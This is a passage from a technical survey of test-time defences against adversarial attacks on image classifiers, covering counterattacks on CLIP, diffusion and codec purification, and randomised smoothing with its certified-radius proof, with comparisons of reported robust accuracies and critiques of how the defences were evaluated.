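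Strong noise is a better test. With noise of up to 24/255, Malik and colleagues found a much larger gap, with the embeddings of attacked images moving further than those of natural ones. Gaussian noise and geometric and colour changes also produced the gap, but it largely disappeared in adversarially trained CLIP models. Malik and colleagues then reversed the rule, starting the counterattack only if strong noise moved the embedding a long way. Clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 70%.

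Wu and colleagues, who developed Hedge Defense, had reported that small noise affects adversarial images more than natural ones. The two findings can both hold, because whether noise changes a label depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary as well as on how far the embedding moves. On their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, noise restored the correct label for most DeepFool images but for none of the PGD images. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so adversarial images were most fragile when the attack stopped early.

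CLIP shows the same pattern. Xing and colleagues reported that noise of up to 4/255 raised accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 only from 2.70% to 3.86%. Malik and colleagues used noise of up to 48/255, without a counterattack, and restored accuracy to 60.5% on images attacked at 4/255.

### Results on sixteen datasets

Xing and colleagues tested the defence against ten-step PGD on 16 datasets, including general photographs, pets, cars, textures and satellite images. They used two counterattack steps against attacks with a budget of 1/255 and five against attacks with a budget of 4/255.

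| | No defence | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD, ε = 1/255 | 2.70% | 39.17% | – |
| Accuracy under PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.09% | – | 20.63% |
| Average clean accuracy | 61.51% | 59.75% | 55.99% |
| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | 59.69% | 49.39% | 34.00% |

At 1/255, Anti-Adversary reached 12.01% and Hedge Defense 13.81%. Averaging CLIP's predictions over nine flipped or cropped copies reached 33.28%, but the result varied by about four points between runs. Three adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored between 20.00% and 28.76%, and their clean accuracy was only 40% to 51%. At 4/255, none of these alternatives exceeded 11%.

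Choosing the number of counterattack steps to suit the attack gives the defender an advantage it would not have in practice. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the attack budget is unknown.

The average loss of clean accuracy was small, but the loss on ImageNet was large. Random noise alone left clean accuracy there at 59.34%, so nearly all of the loss came from counterattacking natural photographs whose noise ratio was below 0.2. Increasing the number of steps from two to five made the damage to these photographs worse. On five other datasets, clean accuracy with two steps was the same as with random noise, which suggests that hardly any natural images fell below the threshold. A threshold of 0.2 evidently does not suit every dataset.

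Raising the threshold catches more attacked images but also damages more clean ones. At a threshold of 0.1, accuracy was 18.14% on images attacked at 1/255 and 61.46% on clean images. At 0.4, the figures were 44.52% and 47.75%.

Two datasets also make the averages look better. PCAM, a collection of tissue images, has two classes, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. CLIP scores only 52.02% on the clean images, and the defence's 47.39% under attack at 4/255 is no evidence that it recovered the right labels. Without PCAM, the average accuracy at that attack budget would be 18.9%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, adding random noise happened to raise clean accuracy by 10.65 points, which offsets losses on other datasets. Without EuroSAT, the average loss of clean accuracy with two steps would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.76.

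### An attacker who expects the counterattack

In these tests, the attacker had CLIP's weights and gradients but did not know about the defence. The results therefore measure robustness to transfer attacks. Evaluations using such attacks had greatly overstated the robustness of Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge the problem and set out an adaptive attack in their appendix. The attacker maximises the classification loss of the counterattacked image, and replaces the several counterattack steps with one:

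x + n + η∇‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖₂

Here η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the noise n. They write that this attack may break the defence, but the appendix doesn't report the defence's accuracy against it. The 39.17% and 20.63% are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the true values could be much lower.

An attacker could also exploit the threshold by adding a term to the loss that keeps τ above 0.2, so that the counterattack never starts. The perturbation would then only have to withstand random noise of up to 4/255, as ordinary PGD perturbations already do. The attack would need to find images that CLIP mislabels and that are also sensitive to noise, but natural images in several datasets already have τ above the threshold.

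Other groups report very different results for the same defence, even without adaptive attacks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tested it at 4/255 with several attack objectives. Accuracy ranged from 0.3% under AutoAttack aimed at the match between the image and its true class name to 25.4% under PGD towards a chosen wrong class.

Against a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, the defence's accuracy was 4.3% in Kim and Um's tests and 69.7% in Malik and colleagues' tests. Both groups used the same eight datasets and CLIP models of the same size, but the models were trained on different data. Malik and colleagues also used five counterattack steps and weaker noise for the threshold test, while Kim and Um kept the published code's default settings. A defence whose accuracy depends this much on the encoder and settings is hard to rely on, regardless of what the attacker knows.

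### Orthogonal exploration

Several groups have kept the idea of a counterattack and changed how it searches. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that moving away from the current embedding is only a rough substitute for undoing the attack, and that plain PGD follows this substitute too closely. At each step, they add a random direction r of length 1, perpendicular to the normalised gradient g, and move according to the signs of

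g + λr

after averaging with earlier steps. If λ were 1 and the entries of both vectors followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the pixels would move against the gradient before this averaging.

Over 16 datasets, this raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 21.22% to 31.02%. Clean accuracy was 58.26%, compared with 55.63% for the original counterattack. Nearly all of the gain under attack came from the wider search, which alone raised accuracy from 21.43% to 31.83% in a separate comparison. None of the attacks in the main experiments took the defence into account.

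Jiang and colleagues also replaced the threshold with a gradual weight based on how much the embedding's direction changes over several noisy copies. They describe adversarial images as shifting more under noise. But with a positive sharpness setting, their formula gives the strongest counterattack to images that shift less, which is consistent with false stability.

### Several views of the image

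Kim and Um counterattack both the incoming image and an altered copy of it, then average CLIP's scores for the two. They rotate the copy by up to 5 degrees, shift and rescale it a little, and sometimes blur or recolour it. To decide how much of each counterattack to apply, they alter each image again and measure how far its embedding moves. They apply a stronger counterattack when the embedding moves further, which is the reverse of Xing and colleagues' rule.

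On ten datasets, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 was 45.2%, compared with 6.8% for the original counterattack. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 58.7%. Most of the protection depends on the geometric changes, since accuracy under attack fell to 6.0% without them.

Kim and Um tested their defence against an adaptive attack, a version of PGD that uses backward pass differentiable approximation, and the defence's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. The original counterattack scored 2.4% in the same test, but the attack targeted Kim and Um's defence, so the figure does not show how the original would perform against an attack that targeted it.

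DI²-FGSM, an attack that made no use of the defence, did almost as well, leaving Kim and Um's defence with 21.3%. It randomly resizes the image between steps, so its perturbations tend to survive geometric changes. Much of the defence's apparent robustness to ordinary PGD therefore seems to come from perturbations that stop working when the image shifts slightly, and an attacker can avoid producing such perturbations.

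### Noise and correction set for each image

A fixed correction can be too weak for a large perturbation and too strong for a small one. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, adjust it to the image's own response to noise. They add weak and strong Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05, and measure how far the embedding moves each time. If these distances are d₁ and d₂, the relative increase is

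r = (d₂ − d₁) / d₁

The noise used for the correction then has a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042r. An image with r = 0.5 gets noise of 0.051, or 13 brightness levels, and one with r = 2 gets 0.114, or 29 levels. ReACT-CLIP averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding in the direction of this average, by twice the distance between them. Unlike the earlier methods, it corrects the embedding rather than the pixels.

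ReACT-CLIP applies the correction only if the sum of r and a measure of how much the class probabilities change under slight alterations is at least 0.7. About 95% of the natural images that CLIP classified correctly fell below this threshold. If the embedding responded linearly to noise, r would be 1.5, so the embeddings of most natural images move much less under the strong noise than a linear response would imply.

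Across 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 61.04%, compared with 23.31% for the original counterattack. Its clean accuracy was 65.38%, about one point below that of undefended CLIP. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 5.52% with the original counterattack but was 59.83% with ReACT-CLIP. However, the attacker computed all these perturbations for undefended CLIP, and the main evaluation includes no adaptive attack.

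### When attacked images do better

Under a 100-step PGD attack, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rose from 58.99% at a budget of 1/255 to 64.25% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every smaller perturbation. The increase shows that the attack at 16/255 was a poor test of this defence.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, since an attacker may leave the image unchanged. Yet on a dataset of aircraft, Kim and Um's defence correctly classified 31.3% of attacked images and 28.0% of clean ones. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) also reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. It found that when a defender transforms an attacked image in various ways, its embedding keeps shifting in one main direction, whereas a natural image's embedding shifts in scattered directions. The paper's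 defence uses that main direction to correct the embedding, on the hypothesis that it points back towards the true class.

The paper presents its result as evidence that perturbations contain information about the true decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that they contain information about the true label, because PGD used that label to compute them. A defence that reverses the perturbation can then recover the true label even when CLIP misclassifies the natural image. An attacker who knew this could choose a perturbation that reveals less about the label, or nothing.

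### An energy-guided defence with a proof

In *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026) change the image to lower its energy, a number computed from the network's outputs. They apply the method to ordinary classifiers, CLIP, and larger models that caption images or answer questions about them. They prove that the altered image is classified correctly "under reasonable assumptions".

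The guarantee therefore holds only when the trained network and the image meet those assumptions. For a classifier with scores zₖ, energy is usually defined as −log Σ exp(zₖ). Lowering it raises the scores of all classes, each in proportion to its current probability. If an attack has given the wrong class a probability of 0.9, most of the increase goes to that class. With this definition, a proof that the defence restores the label has to assume that the true class's score still rises faster, for example because its slope is much steeper.

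## Diffusion purification

The defences described so far use the network under attack to compute their corrections, so an attack that fools the network can also make the correction wrong. Diffusion purification uses a separate model, trained on natural images and usually without class labels. This model regenerates the incoming image to resemble natural ones, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result.

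### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, a program mixes each training image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from 1 at t = 0 to nearly 0 at t = 1,000. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step, and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. Each denoising step therefore moves the image towards more probable ones.

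In 2022, Nie and colleagues turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It adds noise up to a chosen step t*, denoises back to step 0, and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10, t* is normally 100. With the usual noise schedule, a₁₀₀ is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 relative to the image, or 43 brightness levels, compared with an attack budget of 8.

According to *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), the noise dilutes the perturbation, and denoising then moves the image to a region dense with natural images, where adversarial examples are less likely. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of natural and perturbed images grow more alike as the noise increases.

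At the noise level DiffPure uses, however, the noise is far too weak to hide the perturbation. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, here 0.17, while a perturbation that uses the full budget on every pixel has a length of 1.74. Someone who knew the original image and the perturbation could tell from the noisy image whether the perturbation was there, with less than one error in a million attempts. Hiding the perturbation would take noise about ten times as strong, which would also hide the image, so the denoiser has to do most of the removal.

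More noise also makes the denoised image more likely to show something else. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data in two clusters, at 1 and −1. If denoising moves each point to the nearer cluster, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 sends a point from 1 to the wrong cluster 2.3% of the time, and a standard deviation of 1.0 does so 16% of the time. If an attacker has first moved the point to 0.8, these rates rise to 5.5% and 21%.

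Even at the usual setting, purification lowers accuracy somewhat on natural images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports that a classifier labelled 95.1% of 510 CIFAR-10 images correctly without purification and 89.0% after DiffPure. Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purified versions of each image raised the latter figure to 93.3%.

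### Where purified images end up

If DiffPure undid the attack, the purified image would be closer to the original than the attacked one was. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the opposite. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a budget of 8/255, purified them and measured the ℓ2 distance to the originals:

| Purifier | Distance before | Distance after |
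|---|---|---|
| Standard (DDPM) | 1.08 | 3.64 |
| Denoising only, no noise added first | 1.15 | 3.08 |
| DDIM, no fresh noise while denoising | 1.08 | 2.81 |

Visual similarity, scored so that identical images get 1, also fell from 0.965 to 0.796 for the standard purifier. The distance grew on ImageNet too, as it did with other attacks and even when the perturbation was uniform noise.

A distance of 3.64 is more than twice the length of the largest perturbation the attacker may make, yet the classifier still labels most purified images correctly if the attacker did not anticipate the purifier. Paiton and colleagues found that a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough to cross an ordinary network's boundary in the worst direction. The diffusion model's changes are much longer but mostly point in harmless directions.

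A weaker version of the original idea is that purified images resemble natural images as a group, even if each one differs from its original. Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features that a trained network extracts. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the natural one, but a smaller FID did not consistently go with higher robustness across purifiers and noise levels.

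In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They added five random patterns of +16/255 and −16/255 to an image, purified each version ten times and averaged the results. Then they compared each output pixel with the same pixel in the purified version of the unaltered image. They counted the noise at a pixel as removed if the difference was no more than 2/255 for all five patterns, which was relatively rare. Far more often, the pixel changed by a larger amount but always in the same direction, whether the noise had brightened or darkened it. They conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects its effect.

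The maps are weaker evidence than the distances. They show responses to random patterns rather than PGD perturbations, and part of what they show may come from the purifier's own randomness. All five changes are measured from the same baseline. Even if the input noise had no effect on purification, the baseline would by chance be the highest or lowest of the six averages at a third of the pixels, and all five changes there would have the same sign.

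### How purification shrinks a perturbation

Purification usefully shrinks perturbations, but its randomness hides the effect. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly, the results lay at an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. They then fixed the random numbers and purified many slightly different versions of the image, whose average distance from their own centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24.

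With fixed random numbers, the purifier is an ordinary function T, and for a small perturbation δ

T(x₀ + δ) ≈ T(x₀) + Jδ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T at x₀. Purification moves the natural image to a new place, T(x₀), and gathers its neighbours tightly around that place. The attacker's perturbation is still there, but much shorter.

Liu and Wei explain why the perturbation shrinks with a simple model in which images follow a Gaussian distribution. A step of size h along the score multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/v in a direction where the images have variance v. Suppose the variance is 1 in a wide direction and 0.001 in a narrow one, and h is 0.0005. Each step then multiplies the perturbation by 0.9995 in the wide direction and by 0.5 in the narrow one. After ten steps, 99.5% of the perturbation remains in the wide direction and 0.1% in the narrow one. Resetting the constant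 pixels in the padding experiment had the same effect, but there the defender knew in advance which pixels never vary. A diffusion model has to learn the narrow directions from examples, and it leaves perturbations along the wide ones almost unchanged.

The purifier's training data therefore affects robustness. In the MEFA tests, robust accuracy was 35.5% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 but only 7.7% with one trained on photographs of food. Clean accuracy with the food-trained purifier was still 82.8%.

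Liu and Wei then measured robust accuracy with the random numbers fixed and known to the attacker. The table gives the share of a random perturbation's length that survives purification, and the robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

| t* | Length left, DDPM | Robust accuracy | Length left, denoising only | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% | 36% | 3.5% |
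| 50 | 30% | 8.6% | 25% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% | 20% | 34.9% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% | 18% | 43.0% |

Robustness rises as less of the perturbation survives purification. Liu and Wei predicted robustness roughly without attacking the purifier. They estimated how large a perturbation the classifier tolerates at each purified natural image, then counted the images that tolerate more than the shrunken perturbation budget. At t* = 100, their prediction for DDPM was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%, but their prediction for denoising only was further off, at 40.9% compared with a measured 34.9%.

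The purifier that adds no initial noise does better at every setting, and at t* = 100 its clean accuracy is also slightly higher (87.2% against 85.5%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise protects the image by masking the perturbation. The added noise seems to help mainly by making the defence unpredictable.

### What the randomness is worth

The same DDPM defence had a robust accuracy of 71.9% under PGD when the purifier drew new random numbers each time. Fixing the random numbers lowered it to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. Liu and Wei attribute the difference to misleading gradients caused by the randomness, and the remaining robustness to the shrinking.

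Their explanation is that the attacker computes a perturbation for one set of random numbers and the defender classifies the image with another. The perturbations that PGD found for two different sets had an average cosine similarity of just 0.08. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many draws of the random numbers. This produced perturbations with a cosine similarity of 0.17 to those computed for the fixed set, and robust accuracy was 59.3%.

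Liu and Wei tested how much direction matters, using 1,000 images and an undefended classifier. They kept the perturbation's length constant and gradually turned it from a random direction to the one PGD had found. Accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the way. A nearly flat boundary would produce such a drop. The drop also fits the purifier results, where attacks less similar to the fixed-randomness attack left more images correctly classified. But all the attacks they tried on the randomised purifier had similarities below about 0.2, so the relation is untested between 0.2 and 1.

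At least part of the difference is real. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers must find a single perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder, even with perfect gradients, than tailoring one to known numbers. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) concede that the known-randomness setting may be less practical, but value it as a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy. They argue that a purifier is effective only if it withstands both kinds of attack.

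The protection that randomness gives also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If a perturbed image fools the defence in 30% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

### DiffPure's robust accuracy, 2022 to 2026

CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is the setting in which researchers have tested DiffPure most often. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Liu and Wei recount the re-evaluations by Lee and Kim in 2023 and by Li and colleagues and Yiming Liu and colleagues in 2024:

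| Year | Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| 2023 | Lee and Kim | PGD averaged over draws | 46.84% |
| 2024 | Li and colleagues | PGD averaged over draws | 45.83% |
| 2024 | Yiming Liu and colleagues | Random numbers known to the attacker | 16.8% |
| 2025 | Liu and Wei | PGD averaged over draws | 59.3% |
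| 2025 | Liu and Wei | PGD, random numbers known to the attacker | 23.7% |
| 2026 | MEFA | PGD averaged over 20 draws, exact gradients | 41.76% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some groups tested a version with discrete denoising steps and others a continuous one. Still, the later results agree fairly well. DiffPure keeps a little over 40% accuracy against an attacker who cannot predict the random numbers, and around 20% against one who can. Liu and Wei's 59.3% is the exception, probably because their averaged attack was weaker than the others. Their figure also makes the randomness look more useful than it is. Under the MEFA attack, a discrete purifier like the one they tested kept only 35.5%, about 12 points above Liu and Wei's result with fixed randomness.

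The early overestimate of robustness was mainly due to memory limits. Ordinary backpropagation through every denoising step needs too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. This estimate differs from the true gradient of the steps the defence actually takes, and the errors weaken the attack.

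The MEFA program computes exact gradients by saving only the image and the random numbers at each denoising step. During the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time and multiplies the accumulated gradient by that step's derivative. This roughly doubles the computing time, and the gradients match those of ordinary backpropagation to about one part in a million.

Cruder approximations overstate robustness far more. Backward pass differentiable approximation often treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. In the MEFA tests, this shortcut gave DiffPure an apparent robust accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 41.8% under exact gradients. Wang and colleagues explain that the shortcut suits blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a natural image, but not diffusion purifiers, which change even natural images considerably. The shortcut had also overstated the robustness of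 an older purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards low energy. That purifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 54.9% to 6.1%.

If an attack computes its gradients from a single random purification run, they suit only that run's noise, and the defence looks stronger than it is. In the final test, purifying each image only once mainly makes the measured accuracy noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, single runs gave robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%, while averages over 50 runs gave 55%, 57% and 58%.

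The error in the final test can also make a defence look too weak. DiffAttack had reportedly lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. MEFA ran the same attack, tested each perturbed image across 50 purifications, and found an accuracy of 61.57%. Some evaluations count an attack as successful as soon as one random run gives the wrong label, even if most runs would give the right one.

### Compressing the image instead

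Image compression discards detail that people hardly notice, and that detail might include the perturbation. Learned compression models, or codecs, work much like the autoencoders in the dimpled manifold experiments. Most are deterministic and fast, so attacking them avoids many of the difficulties of attacking diffusion models.

*Keep It Real* asks whether it matters how realistic the reconstruction looks. Codecs trained only to stay close to the original tend to produce blur and other artefacts. Codecs trained for realism fill in plausible detail, such as leaf textures on a tree, even if it differs from the original detail. In one codec, CRDR, the user can set the level of realism. These are accuracies for CRDR in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, under PGD with full knowledge of the codec:

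| PGD steps | Low realism, ε = 4/255 | High realism, ε = 4/255 | Low realism, ε = 8/255 | High realism, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Realistic reconstructions are easier to classify even without an attack, but this explains only part of the gap. After 400 steps at 4/255, the defended classifier keeps 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

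The paper argues that this is real robustness and not a result of poor gradients. Hyperprior, a codec that is not trained for realism, does have poor gradients. It kept 78.8% accuracy at 4/255 when the attacker used its true gradients, and did equally well when the attacker used random numbers instead. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when the attacker took gradients from a second network trained to imitate the codec. The same attack left high-realism CRDR with 47.6% accuracy, so the attack was weaker there than PGD with true gradients.

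Liu and Wei found no consistent link between robustness and the similarity of purified images to natural ones. Their result and the one in *Keep It Real* can both hold, because *Keep It Real* varies realism mostly within one codec, while Liu and Wei compare different purifiers and noise levels. A more realistic codec may also shrink perturbations more, which would fit Liu and Wei's account, but *Keep It Real* does not measure this.

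The remaining robustness is modest. *Keep It Real* compares CRDR's 35.9% accuracy after ten PGD steps with published figures of 38.7% and 42.2% for two diffusion purifiers, but CRDR loses nearly half of its accuracy when the attack runs for 400 steps. The codec also lowered robust accuracy every time it was placed in front of one of eleven adversarially trained classifiers. Its advantage is speed, as it processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over an hour on the same graphics card.

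### The strongest purifiers of 2026

Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, NADD, adds far more noise than DiffPure. It keeps the picture recognisable by pulling the image back towards a target during the early denoising steps. The target is the incoming image plus a random offset whose length lies within a fixed range, so the result stays near the input without copying it. NADD stops pulling before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues let the pull continue, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier restored the perturbation along with the picture.

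*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Perturbations disturb how the model relates patches to each other, and its reconstructions get worse. The defence therefore takes PGD-like steps on the incoming image to reduce the reconstruction error. Its best version builds on a diffusion model and fine-tunes it with the classifier's loss. The fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1%.

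The table compares these purifiers with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. In the PGD column, the attack on the purifiers takes 200 steps and averages each gradient over 20 draws.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |
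| Adversarial training, in Nguyen and colleagues | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training, in Dou and colleagues | 91.1% | – | 63.4% |

Both groups report that their purifier beats adversarial training under AutoAttack. That comparison favours the purifiers, because AutoAttack is weaker than PGD against them but stronger than PGD against adversarially trained networks. Under PGD, NADD is 6.5 points behind adversarial training. The lowest robust accuracy is 59.5% for NADD, 62.1% for AMRM-Pure and 63.4% for adversarial training. At this network size, the purifiers are therefore nearly as robust as adversarial training, and AMRM-Pure has the highest clean accuracy. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, NADD's lowest robust accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 66.6% for adversarial training. The record for adversarially trained networks of any size is above 75%.

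The purifiers' figures may fall further, because none was measured against an attacker who knows the random numbers. That knowledge cut DiffPure's accuracy by more than half. AMRM-Pure also corrects images with sign steps, as Anti-Adversary does, so even an exact gradient does not capture how the correction changes with the input. Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE to avoid the problem of randomness by always using the same noise samples. It searches near the incoming image for a point that a denoiser reconstructs well, on average, after noise is added. They report better robustness than earlier purifiers when the attacker knows everything, including those samples.

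Purification looks better on other budgets, since it does not depend on the type of perturbation used in training. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, NADD's lowest figure was 81.0%, against 78.8% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD reached 44.2% under AutoAttack, and the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 39.1%. But the ImageNet table gives no result for averaged PGD, which was much stronger than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

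Unlike adversarial training, every purifier adds to the time it takes to classify an image. NADD takes 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's purifier. AMRM-Pure's best version takes 30 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images on an older card, more than twice as long as DiffPure, but is somewhat faster than DiffPure on ImageNet.

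An attacker can save computation by using a shorter purification process than the defender's. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through a purifier with only three denoising steps and tested them on other purifiers, using ImageNet-type images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The perturbed images fooled a classifier behind DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for perturbations computed on the classifier alone. They succeeded 82.2% of the time against JPEG compression and 58.0% against the most resistant diffusion purifier. Keeping the choice of purifier secret would therefore have given little protection.

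## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. The robustness it guarantees is proven, so a better attack cannot lower it, whereas the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers fell as attacks on them improved.

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method under the name PixelDP, with a weaker guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter later proved the largest guarantee that can be derived solely from how often the classifier gives each label to noisy copies of an image, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

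### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. The smoothed classifier gives an image x the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. Suppose that f gives this top label with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to x + δ for every perturbation δ with

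‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, 90% of such values fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5. The last column shows the most that every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image could change at once within that radius.

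| Top label's probability p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius | Brightness levels per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 | 7.1 |

None of these radii covers the usual per-pixel budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To certify that length at this noise level, p would have to exceed 0.9997.

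With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses an upper bound q on the probability of any other label, and the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an image even when p is below one half. For instance, if σ is 0.5, p is 0.45 and q is 0.20, the radius is 0.18.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

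Perturbing the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem by working out how many votes the top label could lose from this shift.

Imagine an opponent who may design the base classifier freely, as long as the top label wins a share p of the copies around x. The opponent should give that label the points that are common in the original cloud but rare in the moved one. At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

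exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The opponent therefore assigns the top label to every point up to a certain distance in that direction and to none beyond it. The label's region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

The half-space contains a share p of the original cloud if its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The perturbation moves the cloud's centre closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the label's share falls to

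Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The top label's guaranteed share of the votes is above one half exactly when the perturbation is shorter than the certified radius. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the top label gets a fraction p = 0.9 of the votes on the original image, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves that label with at least 61% of the votes, but one of length 1.0 could leave it with only 24%.

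A two-class linear classifier is this worst case. In the worked example of 3s and 7s, the boundary was at an ℓ2 distance of 1.43. With σ = 0.5, the true class would win 99.8% of the votes, which gives a certified radius of exactly 1.43. The smoothed classifier has the same boundary as the original, so smoothing certifies the existing robustness without increasing it.

### What the vote does to the boundary

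On a non-linear classifier, the vote can move the boundary. The new boundary lies where two labels are each assigned to an equal share of the noisy copies, so it depends on an average over a wide neighbourhood. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 28, far more than any perturbation an attacker would use.

A thin wrong-class region near the image therefore has little influence on the vote. Suppose the base classifier gives a wrong label only in a flat layer between 0.25 and 0.35 from the image. An attacker can fool the base classifier with a perturbation of length 0.25. But only 6.7% of the noisy copies of the original image fall in the layer. Even if the attacker moves the image to the middle of the layer, the wrong label gets only 8% of the votes. The certified radius for the original image is 0.75, three times the distance to the base classifier's boundary.

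The averaging can also cause errors on images that the base classifier labels correctly. If the region of the true class were a ball of radius 20 around the image, no perturbation shorter than 20 could fool the base classifier. But nearly all the noisy copies would land outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier would mislabel the image.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that bounded or narrow decision regions shrink and eventually vanish as the noise grows. Some classes are affected more than others. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that cats were the worst class on CIFAR-10, with 67% accuracy at σ = 0.12, compared with 92% for the best class. With stronger noise, accuracy was 22% for cats and 68% for ships.

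### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label. From this count they compute a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they use it in the formula to get the radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains. With σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies getting the guessed label, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

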